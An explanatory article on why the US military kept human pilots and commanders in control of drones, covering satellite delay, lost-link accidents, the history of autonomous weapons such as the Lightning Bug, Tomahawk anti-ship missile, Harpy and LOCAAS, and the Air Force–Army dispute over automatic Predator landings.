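# Why the US military kept human pilots in control of drones that could fly themselves

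## What does the human do when a drone is flown remotely?

A remotely piloted aircraft is an unmanned aircraft that a crew flies from a ground station, using a radio or satellite link to send commands and receive pictures. The best-known American models are the MQ-1 Predator, which the US first used over Bosnia in 1995, and its larger, more heavily armed successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. The US still flies Reapers in combat. By 13 August 2026 it had lost 45 of them in its campaign against Iran, according to the defence news site DefenseScoop.

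"Drone" can mean any unmanned aircraft, but the Air Force prefers "remotely piloted". According to the Mitchell Institute (2017), an air power think tank, the Air Force changed its terminology because people had taken "unmanned aerial systems" to mean fully autonomous machines. In fact, each round-the-clock patrol of four aircraft required more than 150 people, according to the historian David Mindell's 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*.

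Some unmanned aircraft of the 1990s could already fly themselves from take-off to landing, and the Predator had an autopilot. The US military still had people fly its drones, watch through their cameras and decide when to fire. These are separate jobs, and a good reason for keeping a human in one may not apply to another.

### The tasks of a mission

A Reaper has a crew of two, according to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper Unmanned Aircraft System*. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the sensor operator works the cameras and the laser that marks targets. They sit in a ground control station, which on the early Predator was a 30-foot trailer. *Concept of Operations for Endurance Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Lamb and Stone, 1996) set out the plan for using the Predator for Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's combat aircraft. It specified that the pilot had a throttle,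 a joystick and rudder pedals, and relied on a video camera in the nose for take-off and landing. The commander of the first Predator squadron told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*The Robotic Air Force*, 1997) that the aircraft was not inherently hard to fly, but that seeing only straight ahead made it in some ways more challenging than a conventional one.

Intelligence analysts support the crew by studying the video and passing on what they find. The 1996 plan called for 18 imagery specialists to keep one Predator system working around the clock. A strike also involves a commander with the authority to order it and a military lawyer who advises the commander, neither of whom operates the aircraft.

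| Task | Who does it | What the machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off and landing | Pilot, with the sensor operator running checklists | Air Force crews landed the Predator by hand; newer Reapers can take off and land on autopilot |
| Navigation | Pilot, who sets route, height and speed | The autopilot holds all three and follows a programmed route |
| Pointing the camera | Sensor operator | A gyroscopic mount steadies the picture, and some camera settings can run automatically |
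| Identifying a target | Crew and intelligence analysts | Software can help to pick out objects; people judge what they are |
| Deciding to strike | Commander, with a lawyer's advice | Nothing |
| Releasing the weapon | Pilot | The weapon leaves the aircraft only on the pilot's command |
| Guiding the weapon | Sensor operator, who holds the laser on the target | A laser-guided missile steers itself towards the reflected light |

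In a typical strike, the crew and the analysts first describe who is there, what they are doing and whether civilians are near. The lawyer advises on whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force, but the commander decides. When American or allied troops are in contact with an enemy, a controller on the ground often clears the attack instead. The pilot fires only after receiving clearance. The sensor operator keeps the laser on the target until impact and can in principle send the missile wide by moving the laser while the missile is in the air.

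Some of the many people in the table's middle column are harder to replace than others. Holding a course is a solved problem, which autopilots have handled on airliners for decades, but judging whether a man on a roof is a fighter is a completely different kind of work.

### Two crews for one flight

Under the 1996 plan for the Predator, Air Combat Command required all of the system's ground equipment to stay at the base where the aircraft took off and landed. The Air Force later divided the work between two crews, which it calls remote split operations. One crew near the runway launches and lands the aircraft, and a second crew, usually in the United States, flies it by satellite the rest of the time.

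*It takes a team to fly a Predator*, McCann's Air Force article about a squadron in the Middle East, describes how two crews share a flight. The local crew inspects the aircraft on the ground and runs its checklists. The pilot watches the engine readings and data links while the sensor operator checks the camera ball. They control the takeoff over a direct radio link, which needs a clear line of sight between antenna and aircraft and reached about 100 nautical miles on the early Predator. Once the aircraft is up, the crew in the United States takes control and flies the mission. That crew then brings the aircraft back to the airspace near the base, where the local crew takes over again to land it.

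One flight can involve crews and airspace on three continents. In September 2023 a crew in Africa launched a Reaper that a National Guard squadron in Ohio then flew over the Middle East, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. Creech Air Force Base's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* says the arrangement is used because it keeps most of the people at home and puts control of many flights in one place. It also meant that most Reaper aircrew had never launched or landed one, according to Munguia's *SLR*, an Air Force article on the newer practice of doing both by satellite.

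### The satellite delay

The mission crew stayed in America to reduce the number of staff deployed, but a landing crew had to go abroad because the speed of light limits how quickly signals can travel between America and the drone.

The satellites that relay these links are mostly geostationary, meaning that they stay above one point on the equator. To do that they must orbit at a height of 35,786 km. A radio signal travels at about 299,800 km per second, so it needs 0.12 seconds to reach the satellite and another 0.12 to come down: 0.24 seconds from ground station to aircraft. Stations that are not directly beneath the satellite have a longer, slanting path, and Barua, in *Latency-Constrained UAV Operations over SATCOM*, gives a one-way delay approaching 0.27 seconds. A pilot who moves the stick has to wait for the command to go out and for the picture of its effect to come back, which makes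 four trips between Earth and orbit:

4 × 35,786 km ÷ 299,800 km/s ≈ 0.48 seconds

No engineering can reduce that figure while the satellite stays where it is. Other delays add to it, including those from the ground networks at either end and the time computers need to compress and decode video. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, the retired Air Force colonel David Thirtyacre puts the real delay at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds one way, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for the full loop. SatNews (2009) reported a delay of 2 seconds for the Reaper, at the top of that range.

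A two-second delay is dangerous when the aircraft is near the ground. At 100 knots, a plausible approach speed for a light aircraft, it covers about 25 metres in half a second and 100 metres in two. Suppose a gust pushes the nose down. The pilot sees this late and pulls back. Nothing appears to happen, because the command takes time to reach the aircraft and the picture takes time to return, so the pilot naturally pulls harder. When both corrections arrive, the nose rises too far. The pilot pushes forward, and that correction comes late too. Engineers call the first error overshoot and the repeated swing oscillation. At 13,000 feet a pilot can let go of the stick and wait for the oscillation to die out, but a few metres above a runway the aircraft is too low for that.

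Lloyd (2012), in *The Effect of Control and Display Lag*, had pilots land a simulated drone by hand with no added lag, with 240 milliseconds and with 1,000 milliseconds. With 240 milliseconds the pilots flew worse but still landed the aircraft. With 1,000 milliseconds the landings were unsafe on every measure he used. The results show that landing by hand over a satellite link is dangerous at the delays crews actually faced. They do not show that it is impossible at 480 milliseconds, the physical minimum for a satellite loop, because he tested no delay between 240 and 1,000 milliseconds.

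Thirtyacre's own experiment also supports this, though it concerned dogfights. He put 29 fighter pilots through 348 simulated engagements with varying delays. At short delays, they rolled past the angle they wanted. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, their airspeed also began to swing widely because their throttle commands were late too. He calculated that in an evenly matched fight, a delay of 1.25 seconds would put a pilot in a position where they would probably lose.

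The Air Force knew about the problem from the start. Air Combat Command's *Communication Integration and Interoperability*, the communications chapter of the 1996 plan, limited satellite control of the Predator to the flight out and back "due to satellite control-response delays". The delay matters much less on those legs because a pilot in cruise can send the autopilot a new heading or height and let it make the small, fast corrections on board, with almost no lag.

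The same method works for landing if the autopilot is good enough. In July 2021, a test squadron's crew at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada flew a Reaper by satellite to airfields in New Mexico, where it landed and took off again automatically, with no launch crew there. On one of the flights, the crew used the aircraft's targeting camera to survey the runway and give the landing system its reference points, according to Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reported that such deployments once took about 55 maintainers and now need 10. General Atomics, the Reaper's manufacturer, announced in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that satellites in low orbit, which are far closer to the Earth, cut the delay significantly in early tests and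 could serve every phase of flight.

### When the link fails

A pilot on the ground can control a drone only while the link to it works. Faulty equipment or enemy jamming, which is now routine in Ukraine, can break that link. Crews call this "lost link" and prepare for it on every flight by storing an emergency route on board, with set waypoints and heights. If contact drops, the aircraft flies itself to a preprogrammed area and stays there until a crew can regain control (Bentley, 2022, *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*).

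Crews have to keep the stored emergency route up to date, because a route that is safe at noon may be unsafe by evening. In one accident that the U.S. Department of Defense investigated, the local crew had just taken control for landing, and its checklist required the pilot to update the start of the emergency route and send the new version to the aircraft. Crews have also cut the link to an aircraft on purpose. In December 2014, after the generator on a Reaper failed, the crew programmed a route towards an emergency landing team and then switched off the satellite link to save the battery. The U.S. Air Force found that the aircraft reached the team with too little power left for a safe landing, and supervisors had the team ditch it in the mountains.

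These aircraft always carried some automation, and crews trusted it to fly with nobody in control. The automation carried out its commands even when they led to a crash, as two Predators lost in 2016 show. According to the U.S. Air Force, a computer fault probably corrupted the first aircraft's emergency mission, and the aircraft headed for a wrong waypoint at a wrong height, descending gradually until it hit the ground. The crew of the second believed that it had lost its link and was flying its emergency route. The Air Force found that the command link had come back, with the throttle at idle and the autopilot set to hold airspeed. With its engine idling, the aircraft could keep its speed only by losing height, so it descended until it crashed. A year later, a Predator flying from Incirlik in Turkey lost its satellite link and never began its emergency mission, according to Air Force Times'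 *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019).

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation means that a machine carries out a set task by fixed rules, such as holding an airspeed or following a stored route. Autonomy means that a machine chooses among actions by itself in conditions that nobody fully specified beforehand, as an aircraft would if it lost its engine, searched the terrain and picked the safest field to land in.

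Three further terms describe a person's role in a single task. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a step until a person acts or approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time. (Control engineers, including Lloyd, use "human in the loop" more narrowly, to mean an operator who steers continuously in response to feedback.) The terms are misleading when applied to a whole aircraft, because one aircraft can be in all three conditions within a few minutes.

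A crew in South Dakota was flying the Reaper that came down in the Middle East on 31 August 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, signed in August 2026, describes what happened after a damaged wire apparently cut off the aircraft's fuel almost 19 hours into the flight. The automatic restart ran five seconds after the engine failed, without success, and ran again less than six minutes later. The crew then tried twice to restart the engine by hand, although their checklist did not require the second attempt. As the aircraft descended, they searched the desert for flat ground away from people and changed their choice of site a few times. The stall protection activated twice during the descent as the aircraft slowed. The crew lost the link below 2,000 feet. The Reaper came down near the spot they had chosen, and its landing gear collapsed.

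The human was in the loop for choosing the site, because the aircraft had no means of doing it. The stall protection was plain automation, and the crew were probably out of the loop in practice when it acted, because the satellite link had a delay of half a second or more. They were certainly out of the loop for the last 2,000 feet. A routine automatic landing falls between the two, with the human on the loop. The autopilot lands the Reaper while the crew supervises and, in Munguia's words, "can intervene immediately" if something looks unsafe.

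The Reaper was still armed when it hit the ground, but its automation could not have fired anything at any point in those minutes. The Air Force has long been readier to automate flying than the decision to use force. While Predators were still in service, Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that having people physically fly each drone "can't happen in the future". He wanted one pilot to supervise a group of small drones that would largely operate by themselves, with a human still making the decisions about airstrikes.

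Conversely, a pilot flying a fighter by hand can fire a missile that finds its own target after launch. The Pentagon formally classifies its weapons by how targets are selected, regardless of who or what is flying.

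## How much could unmanned aircraft do without a pilot?

American drones flew combat missions without a pilot thirty years before the Predator. The Lightning Bug was a jet-powered target drone that Ryan Aeronautical converted to carry a camera. Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, first sent it over China in August 1964 and moved the drone unit to Vietnam that October. Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, reconstructed the drone's history from declassified documents and interviews.

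### Following a stored route

A transport aircraft carried the Lightning Bug under its wing and released it in the air. The drone then followed a route its crew had programmed, took its photographs, flew to a recovery area and came down by parachute. An officer aboard the launch aircraft could also steer it by remote control, at first using only instrument readings. Almost 30 people took part directly in each mission, and many more supported it. In 1969 other American aircraft flew 75 electronic warfare sorties a month to help the drones get through, and Navy fighters guarded the launch aircraft near the Gulf of Tonkin.

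The first seven missions produced two reels of film, and several drones were lost. By 1972 the Air Force had raised flight reliability to about 90 per cent.

Finding the target was harder than flying. The drone measured its speed with a Doppler radar and worked out where it must be from its starting point, so any error grew with distance. The starting point could be wrong too, because it came from the crew of the launch aircraft. Ehrhard gives the usual drift as three per cent of the distance flown. For a 200-mile flight to the target area followed by a 100-mile photographic run, that comes to:

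- at the start of the run: 0.03 × 200 = 6 miles off course
- at the end of the run: 0.03 × 300 = 9 miles off course

He puts the chance of straying that far at 50 per cent. This was not a major problem for a camera at 50,000 feet, but after 1967 most missions were at low level, where the drone had to pass within a mile or even half a mile of the target to get a useful picture. The drones covered fewer than half of their planned targets before the 1973 ceasefire, mainly because of navigation errors.

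In 1972 the Air Force introduced two remedies. LORAN was a network of radio beacons on the ground, and a television camera in the drone's nose let the remote control officer see where it was going. Both relied on radio signals that an enemy could jam. The camera improved the drone, which could already fly itself, by giving a human more of the steering.

Even so, commanders came to depend on the Lightning Bug. In December 1972, monsoon cloud covered North Vietnam during a heavy American bombing campaign. At the campaign's peak, the drones flew 77 sorties, compared with 12 by crewed RF-4C reconnaissance jets. The drones covered 93 per cent of the targets that needed photographs of bomb damage.

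The D-21, a more ambitious drone, did worse. It was a ramjet that cruised at more than three times the speed of sound and steered by the stars and its own motion sensors. On the first of its four operational flights, over China in November 1969, the guidance failed and the drone kept going until it ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia. The next two flew their routes as planned, but the Air Force and Navy lost the film from both when one capsule's parachute failed to open and a frigate ran over the other capsule in the sea. The fourth drone vanished over China.

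### From take-off to landing

The Global Positioning System (GPS) largely solved the navigation problem in the early 1990s. An aircraft with a receiver could determine its position from satellites throughout the flight, so errors no longer built up.

Some Air Force officials were still uneasy about an aircraft that no pilot controlled from moment to moment. During the 1980s the service had helped develop a huge secret reconnaissance drone called the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System. According to Ehrhard, officials reportedly insisted that the flying prototype carry a pilot to handle anything unexpected, and that the final design have room for a removable two-seat cockpit. The largest version would have cost more than $1 billion per aircraft, so they had reason for caution besides prejudice. Intelligence chiefs cancelled the project in December 1992, before flight testing.

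The Pentagon replaced it with two cheaper drones. One of them, the small, stealthy DarkStar, flew itself from take-off to landing with help from GPS, but it crashed on its second flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1997 that the drone's flight controls had not coped with ground effect, the change in airflow around a wing close to the runway. By then, engineers had developed a fix.

Global Hawk was larger and less stealthy, and was designed to watch an area for 24 hours from 65,000 feet. Starting in 1998, it flew from take-off to landing on a stored plan. People wrote the plan, supervised the flight and could send changes, but nobody had to steer it. Global Hawk went on to serve over Iraq and Afghanistan, so the Air Force was operating an aircraft that landed itself while its Predator pilots were still landing theirs by hand.

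Global Hawk still needed its satellite link to send its pictures home. Barry Watts reports in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011), written for the think tank Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, that the sensors on one Global Hawk could use as much as 274 million bits per second, compared with up to 6.4 million for a Predator patrol. Automating the flying did not reduce the amount of data the sensors needed to send. Global Hawk also carried no weapons, so its success is little evidence of whether a drone could attack by itself.

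### Dividing up an attack

The X-45A was an experimental jet that could make part of its own plan. Boeing built it in a joint programme with the Air Force, the Navy and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In April 2004 one hit a ground target with a guided weapon that carried no explosive, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS*. Two of the aircraft worked together in tests a year later.

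On 10 August 2005 the pair took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California to attack simulated air defences. Boeing (2005) announced the result the same day and gave this sequence:

1. Software on board worked out the best route through a 30-by-60-mile area of the test range.
2. The pilot on the ground approved the plan, and the aircraft entered the area.
3. A simulated threat appeared that was not in the plan, and the aircraft manoeuvred to avoid it.
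4. The software compared the two aircraft's positions, weapons and fuel, and picked one of them to attack the higher-priority target.
5. The pilot authorised the attack, and the aircraft simulated dropping its weapons.

The aircraft then attacked a second simulated target and flew home. They were autonomous within narrow limits, because the software chose among actions when the situation changed. The pilot did not steer either aircraft but was in the loop for the attack and, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, checked the software's plan beforehand.

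It is less clear how much the aircraft found on their own. In the August test, people had identified the target radars and missile launchers beforehand. Accounts of an earlier test, on 4 February 2005, differ. According to the Air Force Test Center's *The X-45A Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Made its First Flight*, the two aircraft were on patrol when they received an alert about the first target. The Air Force Test Center's *Boeing X-45A UCAVs Flew Simulated Combat Missions* (2021) reports that they identified both of that day's threats autonomously. If they were alerted to the first target, they did not have to do the hardest part of the job, finding it. The threats were also simulated, so the tests are only weak evidence that software could recognise a real target, though they are good evidence that it could plan an attack and divide it between aircraft.

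### Landing on a ship

For its own demonstration, the Navy chose landing on an aircraft carrier, one of the most difficult manoeuvres in aviation. A carrier's deck is short and moves, so the aircraft must track its position relative to the ship as well as its position on the Earth. According to NAVAIR, the command that develops the Navy's aircraft, engineers first tried the guidance system on a crewed F/A-18 fighter, and in July 2011 it guided the jet all the way to touchdown on the USS Eisenhower.

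On 10 July 2013 the X-47B, an experimental jet with no cockpit, landed twice on the USS George H.W. Bush. It flew using its own software and GPS measurements relative to the ship, while a mission operator on the ship directed it. NAVAIR's *UCAS demo timeline* lists sixteen approaches at sea: five planned wave-offs (in which the aircraft breaks off and flies past), nine touch-and-go landings and two landings with the arresting cable. These account for all sixteen, so the tally seems to leave out an approach that went wrong.

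That approach came later on the same day as the two landings. The X-47B had three navigation computers that constantly checked each other's results. The aircraft was about four miles behind the ship, with its hook and landing gear down, when one computer's result differed from those of the other two. The aircraft broke off the landing without any human command, flew past the carrier and reported the fault. Its controllers then ordered it ashore, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Northrop Score Historic First With Successful X-47B Drone Carrier Landing* (2013). It landed at a NASA airfield in Virginia. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* describes the error as minor.

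The X-47B's response to the fault looks more like good automation than the drone making its own decision, as Navy officials described it. Engineers had decided in advance what the aircraft should do if its computers disagreed near a crewed ship, and it did that. People made the less predictable choice of what to do next. Still, the X-47B handled a fault on final approach more safely than the two Predators lost in 2016 handled theirs. By 2013 it was hard to argue on technical grounds that a pilot should manually control every landing, at least for a well-funded aircraft with three navigation computers.

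### Weapons that find their own targets

All of these aircraft either carried no weapons or had a person approve the attack. A few missiles could attack without that approval. The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile, in service from 1982 to 1994, could search for a ship and attack it on its own. In *Army of None* (2018), the analyst Paul Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon. The better-known land-attack Tomahawk is a different weapon, which follows a programmed route to a place that people have chosen.

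A ship or submarine fired the anti-ship Tomahawk missile in the general direction of an enemy vessel. Some distance before the vessel's expected position, the missile began to weave from side to side. It scanned for the enemy's radar emissions and used its own radar to lock on to a target, according to the reference entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. The Navy never fired the anti-ship version in combat.

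Israel's Harpy does something similar over land. It flies over an area looking for radars and dives into one when it finds it. Scharre compares it with an American missile, the HARM, which also homes in on radars:

| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Range | More than 90 km | 500 km |
| Time in the air | About 4.5 minutes | More than 2.5 hours |
| Who picks the radar | The person who fires it | The weapon |

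The HARM has so little time to search that firing it is useless unless the crew already knows of a particular radar. Someone launching a Harpy only has to decide that any enemy radar in a certain area is worth destroying. In the Pentagon's later terms, the HARM is a semi-autonomous weapon system because it engages only targets that an operator has selected, while the Harpy is autonomous because, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further operator intervention. The difference is mainly that the Harpy's users let it search a larger area for longer; it needs no more sophisticated software than the HARM.

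The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a miniature American munition designed to hunt for tanks and mobile missile launchers, which are harder targets because they may give off no signal. Its seeker scanned the ground with a laser, measuring distances to work out the shapes of objects below, and software compared those shapes with those of known vehicles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' weapons guide, the powered version could search 33 square nautical miles, using a small jet engine that ran for up to 30 minutes.

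The US military did field a weapon that picked out vehicles by itself, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. It scatters forty small charges, each of which searches for a vehicle beneath it for a few seconds and fires downwards if it finds one. Scharre puts the area covered at several acres, whereas LOCAAS could have searched about 28,000. Whoever drops a Sensor Fuzed Weapon therefore has to know already that a group of tanks is there.

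LOCAAS seems to have worked in tests. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counted five successful flights, one of them with a live warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the last of these tests, in October 2005, it flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, searching for targets and reporting what it identified. By then Lockheed had added a data link and an operator, and human control had become one of the weapon's selling points. SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) quotes a company vice president who counted "operator-in-the-loop involvement" and the successful redirection of the weapon among its achievements.

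### Why the US gave them up

Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the 1980s, explained its retirement in an interview with Scharre. The missile could fly beyond the range of the ship's own sensors, so the crew relied on an aircraft or helicopter to report where the enemy was. The enemy had moved by the time the missile arrived.

The possible error grows quickly. Watts, writing about the Soviet navy's similar difficulty in targeting American carriers, notes that half an hour after a sighting a carrier could be anywhere in a circle of 700 square nautical miles. That matches a speed of 30 knots, at which a ship covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour:

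π × 15² ≈ 707 square nautical miles

The area grows with the square of the time, so after an hour it is four times as large, or about 2,800 square nautical miles. The missile could search for a ship that had moved, but it could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant vessel, so a wider search was more likely to find the wrong ship. McGrath, who called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire", thought commanders might accept this risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Union but would rarely get permission to fire in anything less.

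He also worried that if the missile found nothing, the Navy would have wasted an expensive weapon that it might need the next day. He wanted a future missile to have a data link so that people could update it in flight.

This is one officer's explanation, and the timing suggests another. The missile left service three years after the collapse of the Soviet Union, whose fleet it was meant to sink. The two explanations fit together well, since McGrath thought the risk acceptable only in an all-out war with that fleet. The Navy's later choices also support his explanation. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reports that the Navy began modernising the Tomahawk in 2020, including its communications, and that this work supports the development of a new anti-ship version.

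The recorded reason for abandoning LOCAAS is quite different. Watts writes that the programme appears to have succeeded by 2005 in producing a weapon that could find and attack a range of targets, but that the Air Force "walked away" because senior airmen were uneasy about autonomous robots on the battlefield. The Army continued work on the technology in its own missile programme, which it ended in April 2010. Watts attributes the reluctance to a habit of keeping tight control over attacks and a failure to see the value of weapons that can find targets whose exact position is unknown.

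That is Watts's interpretation of other people's motives, and he clearly thought the Air Force had made a mistake. Five good flights on a test range in Florida would not establish how often the software might mistake a school bus for a missile launcher, so an airman could have had good reason to be uneasy. The two cases also differ too much to prove together that the US rejected autonomous weapons on principle. Crews complained that the anti-ship missile could not tell its targets apart, while the objection to LOCAAS may have been to the idea itself.

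McGrath's worry about waste would not apply to a reusable armed drone, which, as Scharre points out, can search a wide area, find nothing and return with its missiles unused. Missiles like the Tomahawk could not do this, so the poor record of searching missiles does not show that a searching drone would be useless. But the drone would still have the same difficulty recognising its target.

### Which tasks machines could do

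| Task | First shown in these cases | System | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a stored route | 1964 | Lightning Bug, in combat | Programmed the route, launched and recovered the drone |
| Finding and attacking a ship | 1982 | Tomahawk anti-ship missile, in service but never fired in combat | Chose where to search |
| Finding and attacking a radar | By the 1990s | Harpy, in service | Chose where to search |
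| Taking off from and landing on a runway | By 1998 | DarkStar and Global Hawk | Wrote the plan and supervised |
| Dividing up an attack between aircraft | 2005 | X-45A, in simulated attacks | Approved the plan and authorised the attack |
| Finding vehicles on land | By 2005 | LOCAAS, in tests | Chose where to search; could redirect the weapon in the last test |
| Landing on an aircraft carrier | 2013 | X-47B, in trials | Directed it from the ship |
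| Telling a fighter from a civilian | Not shown by any of these systems | None | All of it |

The order in which these tasks were automated differs from their order of difficulty for humans. An American missile could attack a ship by itself 31 years before an unmanned aircraft landed on one. Automating an attack depended on how distinctive the target was. A radar is about the easiest target because it broadcasts a signal that identifies it. A tank at least has a characteristic shape. Neither the signal nor the shape indicates who is standing beside the target.

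The US has also accepted machines that fire by themselves in a few narrow roles. Its Aegis and Phalanx systems on ships and its Patriot batteries on land can shoot at incoming missiles while a person supervises and can intervene. At least thirty countries use defences of this kind, according to Scharre, because a large salvo can arrive faster than people can approve each shot. A missile flying at a warship is also very likely an attack. During the 1980s and 1990s the US Navy also had a mine, CAPTOR, that sat on the seabed and released a homing torpedo at a target up to 8,000 yards away.

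The Predator and Reaper were mostly used for a different job. Their crews watched individual people, often for hours, and had to work out who they were. None of the systems in the table could do that. In 1997 General Ronald Fogleman, who had just stepped down as head of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an unmanned attack aircraft would need "a surrogate brain", which would not come "cheaply or easily". He was right that it would need one, but finding its way to a known target and dropping a bomb required a much simpler one than he implied.

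By 2026 the Air Force had automated the Reaper's landings and flown autonomous drones alongside crewed fighters in a training event at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to DSIAC's *Autonomous Systems*, a page from a Pentagon research centre. The event demonstrated aircraft working together, so it is not evidence that drones can judge who is a lawful target.

Software has also become far better at interpreting pictures since the LOCAAS tests. It can pick out a person, a truck or a rifle in ordinary video, which a laser seeker looking for the shape of a tank could not. It is harder to tell whether a man with a rifle is a fighter. A farmer guarding his animals may carry the same weapon and stand on the same roof, and the video may not show what distinguishes him from a fighter, such as whom he spoke to that morning.

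## Why did the Air Force land Predators by hand when the Army did not?

In 2005 the US Army began developing a drone it called the Sky Warrior and later the Gray Eagle. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, described it as a variant of the Predator that came from the same contractor and would do similar work. The Army's aircraft took off and landed by itself, and its operators were enlisted soldiers who did not need to have flown a crewed aircraft. The Air Force gave its Predators to officers who had trained as pilots, and they landed them by hand. Since the two services made opposite choices with similar aircraft, technology alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

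### How the Air Force acquired the Predator

Army, Navy and Marine pilots flew the Predator on its first combat deployment, from Albania in 1995, but the Air Force sent none. Robert Kinney and David Rayman, two officers critical of the Air Force's attitude to drones, describe this history in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. In 1996 General Fogleman, then head of the Air Force, saw that his service was falling behind and pushed for it to replace the Navy as the lead service on unmanned aircraft.

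His senior pilots were less keen. When the Navy briefed the head of Air Combat Command and his staff of fighter, bomber and U-2 pilots, the staff met the Predator's speed and range with "scoffing laughs", according to Richard Whittle's history of the aircraft, which Kinney and Rayman cite. The Air Force still took over the whole programme on 1 October 1997. Four years later the Predator carried out its first missile strike in Afghanistan.

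Kinney and Rayman think the Air Force has often invested in weapons it disliked, for fear that another service would get them. Their example is the A-10 attack jet, which the Air Force developed when the Army was planning an attack helicopter for the same job. If they are right, the Air Force could have wanted to own the Predator without wanting to change what a pilot does.

Ehrhard's history of the Air Force's secret drones is the best evidence that the service did not simply reject drones because its pilots disliked them. Intelligence agencies paid for more than 40 per cent of American drone development between about 1960 and 2000. The Air Force helped develop every major drone in that effort and operated all of them. Ehrhard blames the poor results mainly on inaccurate navigation and on competition from satellites, missiles and crewed aircraft. He was advising the Air Force's chief of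 staff when the study came out, so he was not neutral, but the Air Force did fly the Lightning Bug drone thousands of times.

The Air Force let Global Hawk land itself, so it had no general objection to automatic landing. But Global Hawk's designers had automated it from the start, whereas the Predator arrived with a joystick and rudder pedals, so the Air Force assigned trained pilots to fly it. Mindell writes that the identities of the aircraft and its pilots "evolved together". Because those pilots could already land the Predator, the Air Force had less need for software to do it.

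### Landing without a pilot

The Army had no such pilots in its drone units, so it needed the software more. GCN (2009) describes the system that landed the Shadow, a smaller Army drone, and reports that the Sky Warrior used it too:

1. A radar antenna beside the runway tracks a transponder on the aircraft and measures its direction and height.
2. Software compares that position with the correct descent path.
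3. The software sends the aircraft commands for speed, pitch and roll to keep it on the path.
4. If a gust pushes the aircraft too far off, the software breaks off the landing, brings the aircraft around and tries again.

Russ Walker, a vice-president at the Shadow's manufacturer, AAI, told GCN that the drone's landing system, made by Sierra Nevada, had flown more than 100,000 missions and that he could remember very few landing incidents it had caused. Walker had an interest in praising the system because AAI sold the drone that depended on it, but 100,000 missions is a long record.

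Satellite delay does not explain why the Air Force landed Predators by hand, because its landing crews were near the runway and did not use the satellite.

Soldiers noticed the difference in status. In The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual*, a sergeant qualified on both Army drones complained that the Air Force "considers itself to be the only branch qualified to fly aircraft". He thought earlier training in crewed aircraft was irrelevant to drones, though he had an obvious interest in that view, as Air Force pilots did in the opposite one.

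### John Young's criticism

On 27 April 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, used his last meeting with reporters to criticize the Air Force. He had ordered it to switch to automatic landing as fast as possible, but it had not budgeted for the change. "We've lost a third of the Predators we've ever bought," he said, according to Stars and Stripes' *Official*, and he blamed a significant share of the losses on the pilots or their ground control stations. He said the Army, whose drones could land themselves, had lost "an insignificant fraction" of its aircraft.

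Young's spokesman then emailed corrections to reporters, according to *Young Slams AF Over UAV Dough* (2009). The Air Force had bought 195 Predators, not the 183 Young had cited, and had lost 65 of them in Class A mishaps, the military's most serious accident category. The spokesman attributed 36 per cent of those mishaps to human error. He also said that his office had no similar data for the Shadow, so Young's comparison with the Army had no figures to support it.

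The corrected numbers allow a rough estimate of how many Predators automatic landing could have saved:

- lost through human error: 0.36 × 65 ≈ 23
- lost through human error while landing, which a defence official put at roughly half of those: about 12
- lost in the landing phase, according to the spokesman: 0.15 × 65 ≈ 10
- avoidable with automatic landing, according to Young himself, who guessed a sixth of the losses: 65 ÷ 6 ≈ 11

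Malenic reports Young's guess in *Pentagon Raps Air Force For Omitting Auto-Landing Feature On Predator Drones*. The estimates agree well. At $3 million to $4 million per aircraft, hand landing had cost the Air Force about $30 million to $48 million in 15 years. That is a real loss, but far less than a third of the fleet. The Pentagon had no estimate of the cost of fitting automatic landing to every Predator, so Young could not show that it would have paid for itself.

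### Comparing the accident rates

The Predator flew so much that accidents per flight hour are a fairer measure than the number of wrecks, but its early accident rate was terrible too. An Air Force commander named Montgomery told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was "unfair" to think of the Predator as unusually accident-prone, since his aircraft were flying about ten times as many hours as a typical F-16 wing in combat. His objection is right for counts of wrecks, but the rate already accounts for the hours flown.

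| Aircraft | How it landed | Period | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | By hand | First dozen years | 13.7 (Class A) |
| Predator | By hand | 2009 to mid-2014 | 4.79 (Class A) |
| Reaper | By hand | 2009 to mid-2014 | 3.17 (Class A) |
| Gray Eagle | Automatically | 2016 | 19.6 (probably all classes) |
| Gray Eagle | Automatically | 2017 | 15.5 (probably all classes) |

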